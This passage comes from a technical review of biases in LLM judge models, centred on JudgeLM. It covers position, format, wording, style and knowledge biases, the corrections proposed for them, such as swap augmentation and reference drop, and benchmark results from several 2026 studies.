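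The proof shows how answer order can affect the verdict, but not which position a judge will favor or how strongly. JudgeLM's three sizes share the same basic design, but with 3,500 training examples the bias toward the first position is 19.83 percent at 7B and 9.34 percent at 33B. The favored position can also change while the weights stay the same. The finished JudgeLM-33B favors the first position without a reference answer, but adding one makes its biases almost equal, at 3.62 percent toward the first position and 4.01 percent toward the second. When Zhu and colleagues hid the reference answer in a 400-word paragraph, the judge favored the second position by 8.02 percent to 2.98 percent. That paragraph comes before both answers in the prompt, so it doesn't change either answer's distance from the verdict. A fixed bias toward text near the verdict therefore can't explain the shift on its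 own.

Research on long inputs offers more explanations. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long text. Some researchers attribute this to extra attention at both ends regardless of content, and others to the network's early layers. Others point to "attention sinks", opening tokens that absorb attention even when they carry little meaning. It is unclear how much of this applies to a judge comparing two answers. JudgeLM's prompt places the answers between an opening instruction and question and a closing set of instructions, so neither answer is at the beginning or end.

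In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive such a pattern from the network's design. Their theory traces each token's influence through successive attention steps, including the connections that carry a token's own information past each step. It predicts that causal transformers start out biased toward some positions, often those near both ends. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average error in predicting each token's measured influence was about 85 percent lower than with two simpler versions of the theory. Even so, Herasimchyk and colleagues describe the architectural origins of position bias as "poorly understood".

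The most direct evidence about judges comes from *Opening LLM Judges*, in which Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off attention heads in 41 judges with openly available weights. Heads are units that work in parallel within each attention step. Switching off a selected set of heads reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. Particular heads therefore account for much of the bias, but roughly half or more of it remains without them.

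Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a common shortcut that estimates how much each component matters without switching it off. Its estimates correlated only weakly (0.31) with the components' actual effects on the verdict, which is a reason to give less weight to explanations based only on attention patterns. The ways order affects a verdict are well established, and there is good evidence that specific attention heads are responsible for part of the effect. It remains unexplained why JudgeLM favors the first position when its teacher favored the second.

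### Swap augmentation

Zhu and colleagues try to correct position bias with swap augmentation, which swaps the two answers, their scores, and the numbers that identify the answers in GPT-4's explanation. An example with the scores "8 6" gets a second version with the scores "6 8". A judge that gives extra points to whichever answer comes first will fit one of the two versions worse, so training pushes it to rely on the content.

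They tested this on the 7B judge with 3,500 examples:

| 7B judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Lean to the first place | Lean to the second place | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without swap augmentation | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| With swap augmentation | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 | 9.57 |

Unlike writing the reasons first, swap augmentation reduced both the bias toward the first answer and the bias toward the second, so consistency rose by 5.44 points. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 0.64 points, which could be chance. The effect was similar for a judge built on the original LLaMA, where consistency rose from 69.59 to 73.50 percent and agreement from 71.30 to 72.41 percent.

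The 7B judge trained on 10,000 examples without swap augmentation is about as consistent (78.25 percent) as the one trained on 3,500 examples with it, but it agrees with GPT-4 more often (78.89 percent versus 76.51 percent). Swap augmentation therefore made the judge about as consistent as 6,500 new labels would have, and saved roughly 260 dollars in labelling. But a mirrored example contains no new information about which answer is better, so it can't replace new labels when the aim is better judgment.

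A net bias of 9.57 points toward the first position remains even though swap augmentation balances the training labels between the two positions. This is further evidence that the bias does not come mainly from the labels. It may be inherited from the base model, or the judge may need many more swapped examples to unlearn it.

In the flower case, the judge trained with swap augmentation gives 8 to the real categorization and 2 to the bare list in both orders. In the earlier arithmetic, d rises from 0 to 6, so the judge now tells the two answers apart, and b falls from 2 to 0, so it no longer favors the first place. Its explanation is less reliable than its scores. When the list comes first, the explanation mixes up the two assistants' numbers and both praises and criticizes "Assistant 2". Zhu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the small overall gain in agreement suggests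 that such improvements are uncommon.

With more training data, the smallest judge seems to benefit less. The finished judges learned from the full training set with all the bias corrections, and their consistency can be compared with that of the plain judges trained on 100,000 examples:

| Judge size | Plain | With all corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 82.62 | 83.57 | 0.95 |
| 13B | 83.01 | 85.01 | 2.00 |
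| 33B | 87.93 | 91.36 | 3.43 |

The gain at 7B is less than a fifth of what swap augmentation achieved with 3,500 examples. The gain is greater for the larger judges, but they also trained with reference answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of swapping. At 33B, net position bias rose from 1.63 to 2.46 points even as the verdicts became more stable, because the corrections reduced the lean toward the second position (from 5.22 to 3.09 percent) more than the lean toward the first (from 6.85 to 5.55 percent). A developer who looked only at net bias would have concluded that the corrections made the judge worse.

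### Prompted judges in 2026

Newer general models that researchers only prompt to judge differ widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on the human-labelled comparisons of MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how far the first place's share of wins was from one half:

position bias = | share of wins for the first place − 0.5 |

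If there are no ties, this measure is half of JudgeLM's net position bias, because each pair is judged in both orders. The first position wins once if the judge is consistent, twice if the judge favors the first position, and never if it favors the second. The results ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which correspond to net biases of about 0.4 and 38 percentage points. The smallest JudgeLM setting would score about 0.07 on this measure, though on different pairs.

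In some model families, the larger or more expensive model had less bias. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.015 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than both the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) and the much older GPT-4o (0.045). Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, to keep the comparison even. These models might do better with reasoning on.

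The same study shows that a judge can give almost the same verdicts every time and still have a severe position bias. When the researchers reran the same comparisons, Qwen3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias of all. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every rerun. Rerunning a test can therefore reveal randomness, but the researcher must also swap the answers to detect position bias.

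Harder questions generally made verdicts less stable. Norman and colleagues measured how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. The median rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Order may have less effect on a judge that can work out which answer is right, which would fit the earlier arithmetic, where a clear difference in content outweighs a small effect of order.

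*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured which position twelve prompted judges favour and how stable their verdicts are. The judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. A verdict for the answer shown first counts as +1, one for the answer shown second as −1, and a tie as 0. The position score is the average over both orders, and it resembles net position bias but keeps the direction. The table shows nine of the judges.

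| Judge | Position score | Verdicts unchanged after the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.13 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +0.24 | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.30 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1 |

Four judges have position scores within 0.01 of zero, yet the share of their verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped ranges from 68.1 to 87.4 percent. GPT-5 favors the second position, but its verdicts are more stable than those of Qwen3-32B, which hardly favors either position. In about two-thirds of Qwen3-32B's changed verdicts, one order produced a winner and the other a tie. In the rest, the same position won both times, which reversed the verdict.

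Within the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, the larger model showed less position bias and was more stable. But the small models often failed to give a readable verdict. Qwen2.5-7B gave one in both orders only 60.4 percent of the time, and its figures cover only those cases. The bias also varied with the question, averaging 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness across all twelve judges, so a single position score per judge hides this variation.

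*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) compares the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Both were asked to pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts, and were shown the images in three different orders. If position had no effect, they would pick the first image 27.8 percent of the time. The 4B model picked it 48.8 percent of the time, and the 8B model 27.3 percent. The 8B model had almost no preference for the first image, but its choice still changed with the order on 43.0 percent of prompts, compared with 59.7 percent for the 4B model.

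Both models always chose their most likely output, so random word choice can't account for those changes. The 43 percent isn't comparable with JudgeLM's 12 percent, because three or four options leave more room for change than two. Seo added the 8B model after the main experiment and stored its weights at lower precision to fit it into memory. But the 4B model behaved almost the same at lower precision, picking the first image 48.2 percent of the time, so precision doesn't explain the difference between the sizes.

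Seo ruled out a simple preference for the letter "A" in the 4B model by replacing the letters with arbitrary two-character codes. The model still picked the first image 51.8 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the images changed its choice on 62.8 percent of the prompts where people's ratings of the images were closest, and still on 53.6 percent of those where the ratings were furthest apart.

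## Format bias: judging with and without a reference answer

Ideally, a judge would use a reference answer when it has one and otherwise rely on what it learned in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues report that judges instead depend on the prompt format they were trained on, either with or without a reference. This is the format bias described earlier.

They suggest that training without references pushes the judge to rely on its own knowledge, while training with them encourages it to rely on the reference text. If the prompt format then changes, the judge still uses the method it learned in training.

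The paper's example is a request for a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. The first answer repeats itself and then drifts into advice about pets. The second is one short sentence that names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter. The table gives the rambling answer's score first, then the short answer's.

| Judge | Prompt without a reference | Prompt with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without references | 4 and 7 | 8 and 2 |
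| Trained with references | 2 and 1 | 5 and 7 |

Each judge picks the short answer with the prompt it was trained on and the rambling one with the other prompt. In both bad verdicts, the judge picked the answer that came first, so position bias may have contributed.

### Is the harm mutual?

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on 7B judges trained on 3,500 examples. The figures are percentages of the 5,000 test pairs, except net position bias, which is in points.

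| References in training | Reference in the test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Lean to the first place | Lean to the second place | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| No | Yes | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 | 26.63 |
| Yes | No | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 | 15.18 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 | 4.33 |

When the judge trained without reference answers is given one, agreement falls by 2.78 points, consistency falls by 5.70, and net position bias doubles. The proposed mechanism doesn't fully explain these changes, because a judge that relied only on its own knowledge would ignore the reference and give the same verdicts as before.

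The position figures also show that the unfamiliar prompt shifts the judge toward the first answer, as well as weakening its sense of which answer is better. In the earlier arithmetic, d was the judge's preference based on content and b was the value of coming first. If the prompt only shrank d, order would decide more verdicts in both directions. But the lean toward the second place fell from 6.72 to 2.81 percent, so b must have shifted toward the first place. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why a reference would have this effect.

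There is much less evidence of harm in the other direction. The judge trained with references drops from 80.15 to 75.69 percent agreement when it judges without one, but the judge trained without references reaches only 75.87 percent, a difference of nine pairs out of 5,000. Their consistency is nearly identical, at 73.40 and 73.45 percent. Net position bias is 2 points higher in the judge trained with references, but that difference could be due to chance.

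The drop therefore seems to come from losing the information in the reference, not from training on the wrong prompt. If training with references had taught the judge only to compare texts, it should have done much worse without a reference. Despite the Mona Lisa example, format bias in this experiment mostly affects judges trained without references.

### Reference drop

Zhu and colleagues train one judge to handle prompts with and without a reference answer by using reference drop, which removes the reference from some training examples. For those examples, they also replace the label with the one GPT-4 gave without the reference.

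Without a reference, the resulting 7B judge agrees with GPT-4 on 76.86 percent of pairs and is consistent on 77.13 percent. With a reference, those rates rise to 80.35 and 81.24 percent. On each prompt, it at least matches the judge trained only on that prompt. The clearest gain is in consistency without a reference, which is 3.68 points higher. In the Mona Lisa example, the judge trained with reference drop gives the rambling answer a 4 and the short one a 6 on both prompts.

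A developer could avoid most of the measured harm from format bias by training with references throughout. Reference drop, which Zhu and colleagues conclude addresses the bias, improves agreement over this simpler method by 1.17 points when the judge has no reference and 0.20 when it has one. Its main advantage is more stable verdicts without a reference.

### Other judges also do worse with references

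Training on the wrong prompt may not be the only cause. Zhu and colleagues also tested two other fine-tuned judges, PandaLM and Auto-J, and GPT-3.5, which they only prompted, with and without references.

| Judge | Agreement without a reference | Agreement with one | Consistency without a reference | Consistency with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.83 | 71.46 | 68.89 | 62.94 |
| PandaLM-7B | 68.61 | 63.77 | 74.78 | 55.39 |
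| Auto-J-13B | 74.86 | 72.90 | 84.34 | 82.84 |

All three judges agree less with GPT-4 when they are given a reference answer. Part of the drop could come from the labels, because GPT-4 changed its judgments on most examples once it saw the reference. But consistency, which doesn't depend on the labels, also falls, by 19 points for PandaLM.

GPT-3.5 loses 2.37 points of agreement and 5.95 of consistency when given a reference answer. These losses are close to those of the JudgeLM judge trained without references (2.78 and 5.70), even though GPT-3.5 had no JudgeLM training. A reference may confuse weaker judges that haven't learned to use one. If so, training with references teaches a skill rather than correcting a bias created by training without them.

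Prompting can teach some of this skill. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 prompted open models on five datasets with human labels. The labels stayed the same whether or not the judge saw a reference, and each pair appeared in both orders. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows average accuracy with three sets of prompts.

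| Prompts | Without a reference (%) | With a reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LLMBar benchmark | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| From the HREF benchmark | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| By Shi and colleagues | 73.7 | 79.1 |

References help with all three, but more than twice as much with Shi and colleagues' prompt, which tells the judge to check facts against the reference, see how closely each answer matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. JudgeLM's prompt only asks for ratings "based on the reference answer". Clearer instructions might have helped GPT-3.5, but Shi and colleagues' models are also newer, so the comparison can't show whether they would have.

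### Larger judges

Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch only at 7B and with only 3,500 examples. They trained their final judges at all three sizes with reference drop, so those results don't show whether the mismatch would affect a larger judge less without reference drop. Later researchers don't appear to have repeated the comparison at other sizes.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Zhu and colleagues placed the reference inside a longer paragraph, although JudgeLM-33B had trained on references that stood alone. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 89.32 percent to 87.78 percent with a 50-word paragraph and 85.59 percent with a 400-word one. An unfamiliar reference format therefore affects even the largest judge, and part of the effect is again position bias, since the judge began to favor the second answer.

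*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions with ones that contradicted what the judges knew. Even strong judges often failed to follow the new references, and the problem persisted across model sizes. This fits the idea that judges fall back on their own knowledge, which can happen even without a mismatch between training and testing.

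### Wording of the instructions

Adding a reference changes the information a judge has. Rewording the instructions shouldn't change anything, but it often does. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 prompted judges the same 880 items under two differently worded instructions. One pair, for example, asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated one version unchanged to see how often each judge disagreed with itself:

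cost of rewording = agreement between two runs of the same prompt − agreement between two wordings

The average drop was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a practically meaningful drop, which they set at 2 points, only for coherence and truth.

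As with position bias, rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal this problem. Llama 3 8B always gave the same coherence rating when the prompt was identical, but rewording the prompt left the rating unchanged on only 66.8 percent of items.

Much of the problem with coherence comes from the five-point rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. JudgeLM's verdicts may be less affected, since a new wording that raised both answers' scores by one point would not change the winner.

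In the Qwen3 family, the inconsistency added by rewording didn't fall steadily with model size. For relevance, it was 3.2 points at 8B, 0.4 at 14B and 3.6 at 32B. But this measure subtracts the judge's ordinary inconsistency, which still affects anyone relying on a single verdict. Without the subtraction, the larger Qwen3 models were more stable on all four tasks. When choosing the better response, the 8B, 14B and 32B models gave the same verdict under both wordings 76.9, 86.9 and 95.4 percent of the time.

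Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark after withdrawing an earlier version, which always put the correct answer first in comparisons, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect. Even in the new version, nobody independent checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgment, so some of the apparent instability could reflect small differences in meaning.

### Score labels and rubrics

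Many judges rate a single answer using a rubric, which describes what each score means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether scores changed when they presented the rubric differently, keeping its descriptions the same, or added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses, for four of their five judges.

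| Judge | Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | Letters instead of numbers | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 30.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 25.1 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 24.2 | 19.9 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 18.2 | 45.5 |

The stronger judges change fewer scores when only the presentation changes, but more when they get a reference. This is roughly what one would want, since a reference contains relevant information and the order of a rubric doesn't. But the changed scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Some scores would also have changed if Li and colleagues had rerun the same prompt, and their figures don't separate out this randomness.

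Rubric order may matter because picking a score from a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied where each score appeared in the list and found position bias in six judges across four datasets. The order of the criteria also had an effect. A generative judge that rates one answer at a time can therefore still favor some scores because of their position in the list.

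Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. They converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6, then compared how often these matched the original scores with how often two runs of the original prompt matched each other. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same scores 97.7 percent of the time when the original prompt was repeated, but only 80.8 percent of the time after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 points. The drop was 24.9 points for GPT-4o-mini and only 2.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

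Kim and colleagues tested seven prompted judges on five benchmarks, and reversal lowered performance in 34 of the 35 combinations. Qwen3.5-122B did worse than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, so they conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. The comparison is a weak test of size, though, because the "A10B" in the larger model's full name indicates that it uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smaller model.

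*JudgeSense* and the tests by Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used general models as judges, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuned judges. Someone using JudgeLM can keep to the prompt it was trained on, and at least one change had little effect on its rankings. When Zhu and colleagues had JudgeLM-33B score three answers at once instead of in pairs, 93.48 percent of the rankings stayed the same. They don't count this change as format bias because the judge still has the same information.

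### Style bias

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured style bias in five prompted judges. Each pair of answers had the same content, once in plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple way to mark up headings, lists and bold type. An unbiased judge would score zero:

style bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for plain prose

| Judge | Style bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
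| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

The pairs appeared in both orders, so position bias can't explain these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no less biased than the cheaper Flash, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a safer choice. On this scale, the 89.5 percent preference for bold type that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo would be +0.79. GPT-4o's much lower score might reflect a real improvement, but the two tests used different answers and different kinds of formatting.

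People might also prefer Markdown because it is easier to read. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 10 points or more, so the gap between people and the judge at 73 percent is uncertain, but the gap for the judge at 97 percent is not.

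Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias toward Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but the bias remained strong in both models.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test that adds a single bullet point to one of two identical answers. The measured preference for the bullet depends on the answer's length, so a developer can't use a style score to predict how much formatting will matter for answers of a different length.

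Soumik concludes that style bias is now far larger than position bias, which was at most 0.04 in all five judges. But he measured position bias with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of different answers and found a substantial position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to a net bias of about 25 points. Style bias is a serious problem in several of these judges, but the test with identical answers doesn't show that position bias has gone away.

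## Knowledge bias: judging what the model does not know

A reference answer can also help a judge model whose knowledge is wrong. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request to sort seven technology companies into cloud-software companies and chipmakers. One answer labels five companies correctly but wrongly calls Google a chipmaker and leaves out Zscaler. It also has a stray sentence in the middle that calls Intel and AMD cloud-software companies. The other answer consists only of that stray sentence.

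JudgeLM gave the list 2 points and the stray sentence 8. Its explanation is inconsistent, because the stated flaw in the list is that Intel and AMD "are not primarily cloud-software companies", while the stated strength of the stray sentence is that they are.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the task lies outside what the model learned in pretraining. The case is weak evidence for that, because the explanation contains the right fact about Intel and AMD as well as the wrong one. JudgeLM also writes its scores before its reasons, so the explanation can't show what led to the scores. The judge may have learned what Intel makes but misread a muddled answer. Asking it what Intel makes would have helped to settle this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report doing so. JudgeLM's usual bias toward the first answer doesn't explain the result, since the winning answer was listed second.

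Their definition covers both missing facts and false beliefs, and elsewhere in the paper they describe knowledge bias as relying too heavily on pretrained knowledge. A false belief does more damage than a missing fact. Suppose one answer in each pair is right, and the judge guesses when it lacks the relevant fact but picks the wrong answer when it believes something false:

share of correct verdicts = share of questions it knows + ½ × share on which it has no belief

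A judge that knows 70 percent of the answers, has no belief about 20 percent and is mistaken about 10 percent gets 80 percent of its verdicts right. It guesses correctly on half of the questions where it has no belief and is wrong on all those where it is mistaken. Swapping the order of the two answers may reveal the guesses, since a guess can change between runs, but it won't reveal false beliefs, which produce the same wrong verdict in both orders.

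### Bias or error?

Zhou and colleagues reserve "bias" for responses to irrelevant features. They class failures of knowledge or reasoning as errors, such as when a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7, and they criticize earlier researchers for using labels such as "familiar knowledge bias" for these failures. By the same reasoning, JudgeLM's verdict on the chip makers is an error rather than a bias.

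Usage of the term "knowledge bias" remains unsettled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists it beside position bias among the systematic errors of judges. This has some merit, because some failures of knowledge cause errors in one direction. Another of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a question about what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The right answer is that the speaker left an awkward silence unbroken. The wrong answer, that the speaker tried to start a conversation, is closer to the familiar phrase about breaking the ice. A judge that relies on familiar phrases will make many such mistakes, all in the same direction. That is a bias only if familiarity counts as an irrelevant feature.

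Detecting a judge's factual mistakes requires correct labels, whereas position bias can be detected by swapping the answers, even if nobody knows which is better. GPT-4's labels may not be correct. If GPT-4 and JudgeLM share a false belief, their shared mistake counts as a success in the agreement measure.

Knowledge bias also needs a different remedy. Training on swapped examples can teach a judge to ignore order, but it does not supply facts the judge lacks, such as what Zscaler sells. There is more reason to expect scaling to reduce knowledge errors, since larger models generally know more, but knowing more does not by itself stop a judge from favoring headings and bullet points.

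### Reference support

Zhu and colleagues address knowledge bias with reference support. They train the judge on prompts that include a reference answer, and the training target is the scores and reasons GPT-4 gave after seeing the same reference. At test time, the judge also receives a reference for each question.

In the chip-maker case, a judge trained this way gave the list 8 points and the stray sentence 3, but its explanation was still careless. It included a claim that the list classifies Zscaler, which does not appear in the list, and left out the false sentence in the middle.

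In the format-bias experiment, reference support raised the agreement of the 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples from 75.87 to 80.15 percent and its consistency from 73.45 to 81.23 percent. Without references, the judge needed between 10,000 and 30,000 examples to reach that agreement. A judge built on the original LLaMA also improved, from 71.30 to 75.15 percent agreement and from 69.59 to 74.08 percent consistency.

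The Vicuna judge lost this benefit when it had no reference at test time. With reference support, the judge therefore takes the facts from the prompt rather than learning them, so someone has to supply them for every question.

### Why the gain shrinks with size

The final JudgeLM judges can work with or without a reference answer, so comparing their scores in the two settings shows how much each model size gains from having one. The figures are percentages of the 5,000 test pairs, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

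| Judge | Agreement without a reference | Agreement with one | Gain | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 81.11 | 84.08 | 2.97 | 16% |
| 13B | 84.33 | 85.47 | 1.14 | 7% |
| 33B | 89.03 | 89.32 | 0.29 | 3% |

The gain shrinks by 2.68 points from 7B to 33B, with a standard error of about one point, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The gain at 33B is too small to distinguish from zero.

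A plausible explanation is that larger judges have already learned much of the information the reference would provide. The WorldPM results fit this explanation, since the larger reward models did much better on knowledge questions.

But the scores may also be approaching a ceiling, because GPT-4's verdicts are partly random and no judge can predict the random part. Suppose 9 percent of the verdicts are unpredictable, and a reference removes 30 percent of the remaining disagreements at every size. The gains would then be 3.0 points at 7B, 2.0 at 13B and 0.6 at 33B, even if all three judges needed the reference equally. Chance could explain the differences between these figures and the measured gains.

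A ceiling that low would be surprising, though, because the plain 33B judge's disagreement with GPT-4 in the scaling table was still falling at 100,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. The 7B judge built on LLaMA2-chat also gives reason for doubt. Without a reference, it agrees with GPT-4 almost as often as the 13B judge, so if closeness to a ceiling determined the gain, the two should benefit about equally from a reference. But the LLaMA2-chat judge gains 2.73 points, more than twice as much as the 13B judge and nearly as much as the other 7B judge. The 1.6-point difference between the LLaMA2-chat and 13B judges' gains could be chance, but it suggests that the gain depends more on size than on the starting score.

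The labels complicate both explanations because they also change when GPT-4 sees the reference. Agreement scores with and without a reference therefore don't measure quite the same thing. A gain, or the lack of one, could come partly from the new labels being easier or harder to predict.

In the same results, references still help the largest judge on other measures. The F1 score, which here seems to weight the three verdicts equally, rises by 6.07 points at 7B, 3.60 at 13B and 2.34 at 33B. Consistency rises by 0.89, 2.22 and 1.01 points, so this gain doesn't shrink steadily with size.

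Zhu and colleagues report how references change the 33B judge's agreement with GPT-4 in five of the 19 categories. Agreement rises by 1.96 points on common-sense questions and 1.78 on writing, but only 0.75 on coding, 0.72 on roleplay and 0.36 on math. Weighted by number of questions, the average gain in these five categories is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.29 overall. The other 14 categories, which include science, history, geography, law and health, must therefore have gained nothing on average. If the judge lacked facts, we would expect references to help most on such factual subjects. Either it already knew enough about them, or its disagreements with GPT-4 there had some other cause.

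None of these figures measures knowledge bias directly. To measure it, a researcher would have to ask the judge each question, then compare its verdicts on the questions it can answer with its verdicts on those it can't. JudgeLM reports only the effect of references, which also change the labels and the stability of the verdicts.

### A reference buried in other text

In practice, reference material often comes as a passage from a document rather than a tidy answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this case by hiding the reference in a randomly chosen paragraph, and the table gives the full results.

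| Reference given to JudgeLM-33B | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.03 | 91.36 |
| On its own | 89.32 | 92.37 |
| In 50 words | 87.78 | 92.35 |
| In 100 words | 87.69 | 91.84 |
| In 200 words | 86.77 | 90.48 |
| In 300 words | 86.25 | 89.26 |
| In 400 words | 85.59 | 89.00 |

Zhu and colleagues take the results as a sign that JudgeLM can find the answer in the paragraph and is promising for use with unstructured references. However, they compare each result only with the score for a clean reference. A buried reference seems to be worse than no reference at all. Agreement is already lower at 50 words, and at 400 words it is 3.44 points lower.

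That comparison has a weakness, because the labels differ again. A judge that ignored the paragraph would give the same verdicts as it does without a reference, but those verdicts might match GPT-4's reference-guided labels less well. Consistency, which doesn't depend on the labels, stays above the no-reference level for paragraphs of up to 100 words and falls below it from 200 words on, so with longer paragraphs the judge's verdicts depend more on the order of the answers than they do without a reference.

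The rest of each paragraph had nothing to do with the question, whereas a search system would normally return text on the right subject. Related text might help the judge or mislead it with details that are close to the answer but wrong. The test also included only the 33B judge, so it can't show whether smaller judges do worse.

### Judging questions the judge can't answer

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it knows. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on the assumption that a model that struggles to answer a question correctly will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

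One benchmark for judge models contains 350 pairs of responses, each pairing a correct response with an incorrect one to the same hard question with a known answer. To build it, researchers had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answer each question several times, and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so style does little to show which is correct. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge with college-level exam questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law. The others cover reasoning, math and coding.

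The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that never declares a tie would score 25 percent if it guessed separately each time, or 50 percent if it picked an answer at random and kept it in both orders. Tan and colleagues report that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that summarizes the results, reward models scored 59 to 64 percent, and fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B by 14 percent.

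GPT-4o's poor result fits the assumption but doesn't prove it. The benchmark keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets wrong, which makes it especially hard for GPT-4o, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may still notice that a proposed solution breaks a rule. Checking is less likely to be easier when the question is about a chemical's boiling point, which the judge either knows or doesn't.

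Newer models do far better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives each of its judges two scores on JudgeBench, and across seven recent general models these range from 66.9 to 93.5. Every score corresponds to a whole number of correct verdicts out of 154, so the scores probably cover only the knowledge questions. Taking the higher of each model's two scores, Kimi-K3 gets 93.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 71.4. Model size doesn't obviously explain the ranking. On the same measure, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which by its name uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, gets 89.6, and Gemma-4-31B gets 88.3. The scores may also overstate how well recent models judge, because the exam questions have published answers and some could have been in the models' training data.

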